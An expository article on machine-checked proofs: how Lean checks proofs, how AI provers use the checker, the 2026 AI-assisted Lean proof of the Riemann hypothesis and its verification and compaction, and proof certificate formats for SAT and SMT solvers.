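# Proofs written for machines and the requirements of a shared proof language among AI systems

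## How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a fixed logical language, with enough detail for a computer program to check every step. Most proofs in journals and textbooks are informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose. They leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in, and checking them takes such a reader's judgement.

The idea of a formal proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the implication Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Checking the list takes no insight, because one only has to confirm that each entry meets this condition. Such lists are far too long to write by hand, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried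 to submit an article in that form.

Proof assistants made it practical to check proofs by computer. A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write formal statements and proofs, which the program checks. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took roughly 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

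Proof assistants differ in their foundation, the logic and axioms on which everything else rests. Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) use dependent type theory, Isabelle and HOL Light mostly use higher-order logic, and Mizar and the main Metamath library use set theory. Hales notes that Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, and the example below uses it.

### The statement and the proof

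The simple theorem "if P and Q, then Q and P" is written in Lean as `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, where `∧` means "and" and the arrow means "implies". Formal statements are only claims, and some, such as `1 = 0`, have no proof.

Every expression in Lean has a type, which fixes what kind of thing it is. For example, the type of 3 is "natural number". Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a thing of that type. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that stating a theorem means writing a proposition `p`, and proving it means writing an expression `t` whose type is `p`. Checking a proof is therefore the same sort of operation as checking that 3 is a natural number, and programmers have had good software for checking types for decades.

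The check only compares `t` with `p`; it does not determine whether `p` expresses what its author meant. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives the example of a sorting program. One can formally prove that the program returns a list of the same length as its input, even if the program doesn't sort the list.

### One theorem in four forms

In prose the proof takes two sentences. Suppose P and Q are both true. Then Q is true and P is true, so "Q and P" is true.

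The second form is a proof script, the source text that an author types into the proof assistant:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line contains the statement to be proved. `Prop` is the type of all propositions, so `p` and `q` can be any two propositions, and `h` is the name of the hypothesis that both hold. Everything after `by` is a list of commands, which Lean users call tactics. Lean keeps track of what is still to be proved, called the goal, which starts as `q ∧ p`. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that a proof of each half gives a proof of the whole, and it leaves two smaller goals, `q` and then `p`. The tactic `exact h.right` proves the first with the right half of the hypothesis, and `exact h.left` proves the second with the left half.

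A script is therefore a recipe for a proof. The part of Lean that follows the recipe is the elaborator. It runs the tactics, works out whatever the author left unsaid, and produces the third form, the proof term:

```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The term is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of `p ∧ q` and returns a proof of `q ∧ p`, much as a program might take a pair of numbers and return them in the opposite order. The script's author never typed the extra `p`s and `q`s, and Lean normally hides them when it displays a term. The term contains no tactics. Lewis (2023), in *Data structures and processes of a proof assistant*, a lecture at Brown University, points out that Lean stores no trace of a tactic once it has run. That hardly matters for `swap`, where the script and term are about the same size, but in serious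 work one word of script can set off a long automatic search and leave thousands of steps in the term.

The proof term goes to the kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each finished proof. The kernel checks `swap` roughly as follows. It assumes two propositions `p` and `q` and a proof `h` of `p ∧ q`. It looks up `And.right`, which turns a proof of a conjunction into a proof of its second half, so `And.right p q h` has type `q`. Similarly, `And.left p q h` has type `p`. `And.intro q p` takes a proof of `q` followed by a proof of `p`, so applying it to these two proofs gives a result of type `q ∧ p`. The kernel compares this with the type in the theorem's first line, and because they match, Lean adds `swap` to its known theorems. If the two proofs had been given in the other order, the types would have clashed and the kernel would have rejected the term.

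This division of labour is deliberate. The elaborator and the tactics are large, complicated programs, and anyone may write new tactics. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to build their own checkers, explains why errors in them do little harm: whatever a tactic does, it has to deliver a term in the kernel's language, and the kernel examines that term from scratch. (Kernels can have bugs of their own, which is one reason to want several.)

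The fourth form, an export file, lets other programs repeat the check. It holds the raw definitions, statements and proof terms of a piece of mathematics, and a checker can read it without using Lean or running any tactics. Here is the core of `swap`, the second line of the proof term above, in the notation of an older specification of Lean's *export format*. The notes after the dashes are for human readers.

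```
1 #NS 0 And
2 #NS 1 intro      -- the name And.intro
3 #NS 1 left       -- the name And.left
4 #NS 1 right      -- the name And.right
0 #EV 0            -- h
1 #EV 1            -- q
2 #EV 2            -- p
3 #EC 4            -- And.right
4 #EA 3 2          -- And.right p
5 #EA 4 1          -- And.right p q
6 #EA 5 0          -- And.right p q h
7 #EC 3            -- And.left
8 #EA 7 2          -- And.left p
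9 #EA 8 1          -- And.left p q
10 #EA 9 0         -- And.left p q h
11 #EC 2           -- And.intro
12 #EA 11 1        -- And.intro q
13 #EA 12 2        -- And.intro q p
14 #EA 13 6        -- ... with the proof of q
15 #EA 14 10       -- ... and the proof of p
```

Each line defines one numbered item, and later lines refer to it by number. Names and expressions are numbered separately. `#NS` builds a name, `#EC` refers to something by name, and `#EA` applies one expression to another. `#EV` identifies a variable by counting outwards from the nearest one, so `h` is 0, `q` is 1 and `p` is 2. Ten more lines would supply the names and types of the three variables and wrap the whole expression in `fun`. That makes 30 lines for a proof that took two sentences of prose, and the file still needs the theorem's statement and the definition of "and". Lean's current exporter writes the same kind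 of information in JSON, a common data format, with one object per line.

Even simple facts can produce long export files. In the discussion thread for Breitner's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a public test site for checkers, James E. Hanson mentioned the export of a basic fact of arithmetic, n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, which takes 572 lines including the definitions it depends on. Julian Berman, who was helping to write a checker in Python, found the files too long and noisy for a human and had stopped looking at them. Programs can still read them easily, and by late November 2026 the arena listed more than a dozen checkers that do, most of them written in the programming language Rust and one in assembly code.

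### Axioms, gaps and libraries

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof, and anyone can add one to a Lean file with a single line. This is convenient but dangerous. In an example from Lean's textbook, one line adds `False`, the statement that is never true, as an axiom, and the next line uses it to prove that 1 = 0. The kernel accepts the proof because the second line follows from the first.

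Lean has three axioms that mathematicians use routinely. One lets a proof pick an element from any collection that has at least one. Another treats two propositions as equal when each implies the other, and the third covers constructions that merge objects counted as the same. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem relies on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The list is empty for `swap`, while for a typical theorem of modern mathematics it should contain one or more of these three axioms and no others.

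The listing also shows unfinished work. An author types `sorry` as a placeholder where a proof is missing. Lean issues a warning but treats the gap as filled, so the author of a large project can lay out the main argument first, with `sorry` at the hard places, and give each gap to someone else. Lean turns the placeholder into an axiom named `sorryAx`, which stays in the axiom listing of everything that depends on it. The listing therefore shows gaps that the editor's check marks can miss. According to Lean's reference manual, a check mark appears next to a theorem even when an earlier result that it uses still contains `sorry`.

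Those earlier results mostly come from a library, a collection of formal definitions and theorems that other proofs import. Lean's main library is Mathlib. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard fact about vectors, cites it by name, and the name appears in the proof term just as `And.intro` appears in the term for `swap`. According to the documentation of Lean's official exporter, an export file contains the requested theorems and everything they depend on, so a short proof that relies on many earlier results makes a large file.

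A proof that cites a theorem needs the theorem's statement and almost never its proof. Lean builds this into its logic by treating any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. It can also generally check many proofs in parallel, because the correctness of one does not depend on the details of another.

### How AI systems use the checker

An AI prover is a system that writes proof scripts, today usually with a large language model at its centre. The model proposes a script, the proof assistant runs it and returns any errors, and the model repairs the script and tries again. Suppose a model wrote `exact h.left` for the first goal of `swap`. Lean would report that `h.left` proves `p` where the goal is `q`. The error identifies which line failed and what it should have proved, so the model's next attempt will probably be right. On a hard theorem this loop may run thousands of times, over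 hundreds of intermediate results, until no error and no `sorry` remains. The process can succeed even if most of the model's guesses are wrong, because a bad guess uses some computing time but the kernel keeps it out of the finished proof.

Almost all the error messages in this loop come from the elaborator and refer to the script and its goals. A system that wrote raw proof terms for the kernel would get much less detailed feedback, which helps explain why AI provers write in the language designed for people.

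Autoformalization, in which an AI translates informal mathematics into a formal language, uses the same loop. The system reads a paper or a textbook chapter, writes formal versions of the definitions and theorems, and then works through the proofs with the original as a guide. Hales says it became a practical tool in 2026. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a formal proof of the prime number theorem this way, but people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came a year later.

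### Script or proof term

Suppose one AI system has proved a result that another system will build on. The first system could send the script, which is short, shows some of the strategy, and lets the receiver edit it, for instance to prove a slightly stronger result. But the script only works with the right versions of Lean, its tactics and its library, since an update that changes how a tactic behaves can break it. The receiver also has to run the script, and Lean's manual warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the computer where they run.

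The first system could instead send the proof term in an export file. Any program that implements Lean's logic can then check the proof without searching or guessing. But the proof term is long, and it gives no hint of how the author found the proof or which of its thousands of steps contain the main idea. This may not matter to a receiver who only wants to cite the theorem, but it will make the argument hard to adapt.

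In the 2023 lecture, Lewis compared these languages and left open what the export language and the tactic language should look like. At that time, people wrote nearly all scripts. Designers made the script for people to write and the proof term for a program to check. They did not plan for AI systems that write proofs, read other systems' proofs and reuse them at a scale of millions of lines. Should such systems exchange scripts, proof terms or another form?

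## What it means to write a proof for a machine

A theorem usually has many proofs, and an author can write each of them in many ways. A textbook author chooses among these with students in mind. An author, human or AI, writes a proof for a machine when they choose its form to reduce the computing time and memory that a machine reader uses, including on failed attempts. The form is everything that can change while the theorem stays the same: the route of the argument, its division into lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove the main one), the names of those lemmas, and how much each step leaves the reader to work out. The reduction is relative, so the test is whether the same reader would have needed less time and memory with another text proving the same theorem.

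### Three machine readers

At least three kinds of machine read proofs, and they need different things. The simple fact 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 is enough to illustrate the differences.

A checker only has to accept or reject a proof. It works best when the steps are explicit, need no search, and use little memory. In Lean, the one-word proof `rfl` (for "reflexivity") makes the kernel compute both sides of an equation and confirm that they agree. This takes very little computation when the numbers are small. In a large calculation, however, even a short script can be slow to check, because one line may require millions of arithmetic steps.

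The second reader is a prover that builds on the result, such as an AI system that cites it while proving a different theorem. It will almost never need 3 + 4 = 4 + 3. It needs the general lemma that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers, even though that proof requires an induction and takes more work to check than one small sum. The prover also has to find the lemma among hundreds of thousands of others, which is easier if the names are predictable. Lean's libraries build names out of the statements. For example, `LFunction_ne_zero_of_half_lt_re` is the name of a theorem that an L-function is not zero if one half is less than the real part of its argument. A prover that knows the convention can often guess a name before it searches.

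The third reader is a language model that learns to write proofs by training on existing ones. Training takes computing time for every word, so short proofs take less. Proofs should be easier to imitate if they handle the same kind of problem in the same way each time. But if a model trained on ten thousand different sums with the proof `rfl`, it would learn very little after the first few. Comments may help the model because they connect the formal text to ordinary language, but a checker that reads an export does not receive them.

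These needs partly overlap. If an argument uses a lemma fifty times, proving it once saves the checker from checking the same proof forty-nine more times, and a later prover may also cite the lemma. The needs also conflict, since automatic tactics keep the script short for the model but can lengthen the proof term for the checker. Calling a proof "machine-oriented" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which machine is meant.

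A proof may be unread only because nobody has opened the file, or unreadable because people cannot follow it even when they try, but neither property makes it a proof for machines. Suppose someone replaced the name of every lemma in a clear formal proof with a random string. People would soon get lost. A checker would run much as before, because it treats names as labels, but an AI prover looking for a useful lemma would do worse. The change would make the proof unreadable without reducing the work for any machine. General lemmas, descriptive names and comments help both AI provers and people.

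### The Riemann hypothesis release

The best-known recent proof that people could not read is a good test of the definition. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread out within a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, ….

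Alpöge published the proof as Lean source code with a four-page note and no explanatory paper. The interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which Lean calls modules. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Volunteers who unpacked the archive found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments at all, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports. (Another count found comments in a single file.)

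In the note, Alpöge said the paper was missing because a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages. The following Monday he wrote on X that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end".

### The record of the checks

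Other people began checking the proof within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks that he ran at MIT with the coding agent Claude Code. The export takes up 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB when compressed. It contains about 1.47 million declarations, meaning named definitions and theorems, many of which Lean generates by itself. The five headline theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. By 22:05 UTC on the day of release, the programs had given these results:

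| Program | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | all 175,187 source files | no errors | finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Lean's kernel, module by module | all compiled files | accepted | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, matching version | all compiled files | accepted, five of them on a second try | finished about 21:55 UTC |
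| Lean's kernel, default and "paranoid" modes | full export | still running | one thread only |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | full export | declined to judge | – |
| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | – | could not read files from Lean 4.33 | – |

The nanoda run used at most 37 hours of single-thread processor time, and the con-leche run at most three and a half. Con-leche thus checked the same proof in about a tenth of the processor time, so checking time depends on the checker's design as well as on the author's choices. Memory was a bigger obstacle for anyone with an ordinary computer. Con-leche needed about 50 GB, and Comparator, the official tool that also checks whether the theorem is the intended one, needed roughly 100 GB.

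The failures came from features of the text that a considerate author could have avoided. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped at one definition among 1.47 million declarations because it was a reflexive inductive type, which they did not support. In such a type, one way of building a member starts from a function whose outputs are members of the type. Lean proofs can do without reflexive types. In *Riemann con leche*, an account of coming to write con-leche, Breitner (2026) describes a tool that rebuilds any inductive type from a handful of very basic ones.

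Lean4lean at first failed to finish five files, all of which contained the command `decide +kernel`. This command settles a question by calculation, and the script is one line long because it leaves all of the calculation to the checker's kernel. Lean4lean hit its default step limit on these files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, and the proof passed them all. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, which con-ron had also accepted. The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, although a day later Maier still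 described that run as unfinished. This discrepancy hardly affects the verdict, because the same kernel had already accepted every module separately.

### What each reader got

Machines could check the proof, and one with enough memory could do it in minutes. But nothing suggests that anyone had tried to reduce the computing resources that checking required.

A prover that only needs to cite the theorem can do so easily, because the five main theorems have conventional names and the library depends directly only on Mathlib. Within two days, someone combined the library with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that the combined result passed a full Comparator run.

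The inside of the proof is much harder to use, though it may hold more of value. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, describes how a community project called rh-trim took the proof apart. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the whole. The rest builds the tools for it, including a good deal of established mathematics that Lean's library lacked. A prover working in number theory could use many of those tools, but it would have to find them among 819,000 theorems with almost no comments. The archive also came without a licence, so even if a prover found the right lemma, its owner might not have the right to copy it.

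The release's size is a drawback for training models. If an AI company added the release to a collection of all human-written Lean code, it would probably make up more than half of the total. A model trained on the result would learn much of its style from one project whose own author thinks most of the code is unnecessary.

The form seems to suit the writer better than any of these readers. The files average about 99 lines. Small files are convenient while a proof is being written, because after a change Lean has to recompile only the edited file and those that depend on it. An AI system that keeps whatever the kernel accepts has no reason to tidy up unless someone asks it to. This is an inference from the finished text, but Alpöge's remarks fit it. In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he predicts that others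 will simplify the argument massively and "likely immediately". In a later post, he writes that he "was yoloing a lot in there".

### Attempts to explain the proof

The proof served people worst of all. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that on the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they were and placed this one last. A person could learn what had been proved by reading only about twenty lines, by the count in Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, but would have to read the other 17 million to learn why it was true.

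Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the source. In outline it has three stages:

1. The proof bounds certain sums over the primes. At every point x of suitable ranges, which it can find as far out as it likes, the combined sums exceed their expected size by hardly more than the square root of x.
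2. A zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in those sums that the bound rules out, so there are no zeros there.
3. The functions have a mirror symmetry about the line, so a zero on the left would imply one on the right. All the zeros in question therefore lie on the line itself.

Number theorists understand the second and third stages well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which draws on large parts of modern number theory.

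A longer guide, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), stops at the same place. This 265-page working draft, written with three AI systems, retells the argument for the zeta function in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, which corresponds to the hard first stage, and two smaller estimates. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further assumptions in classical terms and proves none of them outright. Readers of the 22 November version still had to go to the Lean code for that part of the proof.

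### Two editions for different readers

The simplification Alpöge had predicted took five days. The volunteers at rh-trim had first tried deleting everything the final theorems did not use. According to Jay, this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all of the 17 million lines contributed to the result, so a much shorter proof would have to reach it differently.

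On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation, with direction from Sernau and colleagues. Sernau disclosed only the general method, which was to unfold the definitions into one long, flat proof, look for simplifications that the boundaries between files had hidden, and then pack the result up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

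The rewrite comes in two editions. The compact one aims for the least code and has about 76,000 lines of it. The readable one has about 300,000 lines of code, a clearer structure, and plenty of documentation and guidance for human readers. Jay's figure of a cut of more than 99.5% slightly overstates the reduction in the compact edition, because it compares every line of the original with only the code lines of the new version. With blank lines and comments included, the compact edition has 113,000 lines, about 1/150 of the original's length.

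Jay reports that the original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the compact version takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 GB of memory, provided that a compiled copy of Mathlib is already there. Rubinstein's team checked the compact version the next day with six kernels, including Lean's own in both modes. All six accepted it, and the whole run took five hours. The compact version has an open-source licence, so other projects may copy and adapt its lemmas.

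The original fails the test for a proof written for machines, since it could be rewritten this much shorter within a week. Machines could check it, but it kept whatever form it had when the last gap was filled. The compact edition comes much closer to passing, because someone chose its form to make it short. The readable edition, written with a different aim, proves the same theorems with four times as much code.

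The compact edition minimises lines of script, which is only a rough measure of the work any particular machine must do. A model in training processes the script itself, so it benefits directly. A checker processes the proof term, which may not shrink in proportion to the script. A prover looking for lemmas might get more help from the readable edition's documentation, even though it was written for people.

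The shorter proof is still long by the standards of mathematics. Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, but he scales that down from an estimate of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called a joke. The same calculation gives about 310 pages if it starts from 60,000. Both results assume that a line of the compact code contains no more mathematics than a line of the original, but it very likely contains more. When the new editions came out, no mathematician had read all of either one.

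The compact edition is probably not the shortest possible either. Jay quotes a developer who was writing their own version with GPT-6.2 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a $100 subscription. The developer had finished about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared.

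## Certificates: proofs made only to be checked

For more than a decade, programs called SAT solvers have written proofs meant only for a checker. A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Engineers use these solvers to look for faults in hardware and software, and mathematicians use them on problems that come down to a huge but finite number of cases.

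If the formula is satisfiable, the solver prints the values it found, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there are no values to check, and the solver's answer alone is weak evidence because the solver is a large, heavily optimised program that may have bugs. It therefore also writes a certificate, a record that lets a much simpler program confirm the answer.

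### A certificate in two lines

Solvers work on formulas in a standard form. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as "a" or "not a". A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and the formula requires all its clauses to hold at once. Here is a formula with four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each clause rules out one of the four possible combinations of values, so no combination satisfies all the clauses. A certificate can show this by unit propagation, which is simple mechanical reasoning. If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Making it true may leave another clause with a single open literal, and the step repeats. The process stops when nothing more follows, or when every literal of some clause is false, which is a contradiction.

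The basic rule of these certificates is reverse unit propagation, or RUP. It allows adding a clause to the formula if assuming the clause's negation leads to a contradiction by unit propagation. The certificate is a list of such clauses ending with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true.

For the formula above, the certificate consists of the clause "a" and then the empty clause. To check "a", the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false, so the checker adds "a" to the formula as clause 5. The empty clause has no literals to negate, so the checker assumes nothing. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 makes b true, and both literals of clause 4 are then false, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

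In the usual file format, numbers stand for variables, a minus sign stands for "not", and a zero ends each list. With a as 1 and b as 2, the whole certificate is:

```
1 0
0
```

This leaves the checker to find out which clauses produce the contradiction. That is trivial with four clauses and expensive with millions. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, point out that a checker may have to propagate thousands of literals to confirm one added clause. Their format, LRAT, removes the search. Every clause gets a number, and each new one comes with hints, the numbers of the clauses to use in the order in which to use them:

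```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only the literal 1, with hints 1 and 2. The second adds the empty clause as clause 6, with hints 5, 3 and 4. The checker looks up each hinted clause and confirms that it has exactly one open literal left, or none for the last hint. If a hint is wrong, the checker rejects the step without searching for another hint.

Hints increase the small certificate from three numbers to twelve. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that hints in a forerunner of LRAT enlarged one certificate for a real problem from 175 to 389 terabytes.

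### What DRAT adds

Most solvers write proofs in DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology), a format without hints. One of the two things it adds to RUP is deletion. A line can remove a clause that later steps no longer need, so the checker uses less memory and searches less. A deletion needs no check, because removing a clause cannot make a formula harder to satisfy.

The other is the RAT rule, which admits some clauses that do not follow from the formula. It guarantees only that adding such a clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable. That is enough for a refutation, since a formula that contains the empty clause is unsatisfiable, so the original must have been unsatisfiable too.

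The test uses one literal of the new clause C as a pivot. For every clause D that contains the pivot's negation, it merges C with the other literals of D, and each merged clause must pass the RUP test. To see why adding C is safe, suppose some values satisfy the formula but make every literal of C false. Flipping the pivot's value makes C true. The flip can make a clause false only if that clause contains the pivot's negation, and the test guarantees that each such clause has another true literal.

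With this rule, a solver can introduce abbreviations for use in later steps. It can let a new variable d stand for "a and b" by adding the clauses "d or not a or not b", "not d or a" and "not d or b". None of these clauses follows from the formula, since d was not in it, but adding them does not change whether the formula is satisfiable.

In the tool chain that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues describe, a solver writes a DRAT proof, a fast unverified program works out the hints and writes an LRAT proof, and a formally verified checker checks the result. Nobody has to trust the unverified program, because the final check fails if that program makes a mistake. The program may even turn an incorrect DRAT proof into a correct LRAT one.

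### Certificates too large to keep

The best-known certificate answers whether one can colour the positive whole numbers with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their formula has one variable for each number, true for one colour and false for the other. Each triple adds two clauses, which together require at least one number of each colour. Since a valid colouring stays valid when the colours are swapped, they fixed the colour of 2,520, a step that the RAT rule can justify.

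"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" splits the problem into a million cases. Solving them took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores, and produced a certificate of almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. That was still too large to publish, so the researchers released 68 gigabytes of files that describe the division into cases. Anyone could use these to regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000.

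Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They found a partial explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so no colour is left for 7,825. But this explanation came from a separate computation on the satisfiable formula for 7,824, and it doesn't explain why those four numbers must have those colours.

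A year later, *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) raised the record tenfold with a certificate of more than two petabytes (2,000 terabytes). The paper proved that 160 is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers 1 to n with five colours and avoid a + b = c in a single colour. Solving the problem took over 14 years of processor time, and checking the certificate with a formally verified checker took a little more than 36.

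Such files no longer need to be stored. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that every set of 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, contains an empty hexagon. Its solver, CaDiCaL, wrote LRAT directly and passed it to a verified checker while still running. The checker's memory use need not grow with the certificate either. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) found that at most 0.2% of the clauses in a 491-gigabyte certificate were in use at any moment, so less than 4 gigabytes of memory was enough.

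The drawback is that a doubtful reader has to solve the problem again. That may be true even when the original team published an archive. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive for the Pythagorean triples was dead.

### How one format won

The SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, did a lot to spread these certificates. In 2013 its certified tracks accepted several formats, and every entrant chose one based on RUP, according to the competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014). From 2014 the competition accepted only DRAT. A later competition page, also called *Certified UNSAT*, explains that the competition left out resolution proofs, an older kind that spells out every inference, because entrants found them too complicated to produce and too large to store.

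The SAT Competition has required proofs in its main track since 2016, according to Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues. Under its 2026 rules (*Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*), one wrong certificate disqualifies a solver. Entrants can now choose among three proof checkers, DPR, GRAT and VeriPB, and the competition's *Output Format* lists verified pipelines for them.

VeriPB departs furthest from clauses, because its certificates consist of inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1. This format suits counting arguments. Suppose three pigeons each need a place in one of two holes, and each hole holds one pigeon. Adding up the pigeons' requirements gives a total of at least 3, while adding up the holes' capacities gives at most 2, so a few additions produce a contradiction. RUP proofs of the same fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons unless they introduce new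 variables. The documentation for the SAT Competition (2026) describes a convenient "augmented" format for solvers and a stricter "kernel" format for CakePB, the verified checker, a split similar to that between DRAT and LRAT. The 2026 contest for solvers of such inequalities also requires VeriPB in its certified tracks, according to CRIL, the French laboratory that publishes its rules.

AI systems have begun to write the checkers as well. In Philipp's *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote an LRAT checker and its proof of correctness, and a person reviewed only the specifications. On one thread, the checker was as fast as the best unverified checker. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an established verified checker, though cake_lpr's guarantee also covers the machine code. The project also found soundness bugs in three proof checkers, including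 drat-trim, which is often used to convert DRAT proofs to LRAT. A verified check of the resulting LRAT file keeps such a bug from causing an invalid proof to be accepted.

### Why SMT solvers have no common format

SMT solvers ("satisfiability modulo theories") extend the same approach to formulas that contain arithmetic, functions and other mathematical vocabulary. A SAT solver treats "x > 0" and "x < 0" as two unrelated variables that could both be true. An SMT solver adds the clause "not (x > 0) or not (x < 0)", which unit propagation cannot justify because it follows from arithmetic. The certificate therefore needs rules for arithmetic and for every other theory the solver supports. It must also justify the rewriting that solvers do before they start. Even the contradiction between a = b, p(a) and not p(b) takes eight steps in the format that Philipp's agents designed.

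Developers have proposed many proof formats for SMT solvers. Alethe has a fixed set of rules, and several solvers can write it. LFSC and its successor Eunoia are frameworks for defining a solver's rules, so that one checker can handle different sets of rules. The solver cvc5 now uses the CPC rules, which are defined in Eunoia. According to cvc5's *Proof format*, CPC follows the solver's internal reasoning, even where this departs from SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT problems. Another major solver, z3, has its own format. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) concluded that none of the proposed formats had become a standard.

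Checking suffers as a result. *Sundance* (2026), which describes a new SMT solver, reports that users rarely check SMT proofs, even in program verification, where a wrong answer may let a faulty program through. Proof checkers also have to keep up with changes in each solver. According to *Lean-SMT* (2025), the verified checker SMTCoq can read proofs only from versions of the solver veriT up to 2016. Lean-SMT replays cvc5's proofs inside Lean, a looser arrangement that its developers found easier to adapt when cvc5 changed.

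The two histories differ mainly in how much work a solver must do to produce a proof. A SAT solver works by learning new clauses, and nearly all of them already satisfy the RUP rule. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) observes that the solver can write each clause to a file as it finds it. Another program then does the hard work of finding the hints. An SMT solver has to record many kinds of reasoning, and according to *Sundance* it may have to switch off some optimisations to do so.

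The contests reinforced the difference. At SMT-COMP (2023), the main contest for SMT solvers, 22 solvers entered the main track and four, each with its own checker, entered an unranked exhibition of proofs. The 2026 rules (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026) list five tracks, none for proofs. But contest rules alone cannot explain DRAT's success, because SAT entrants had already settled on RUP when they still had a choice.

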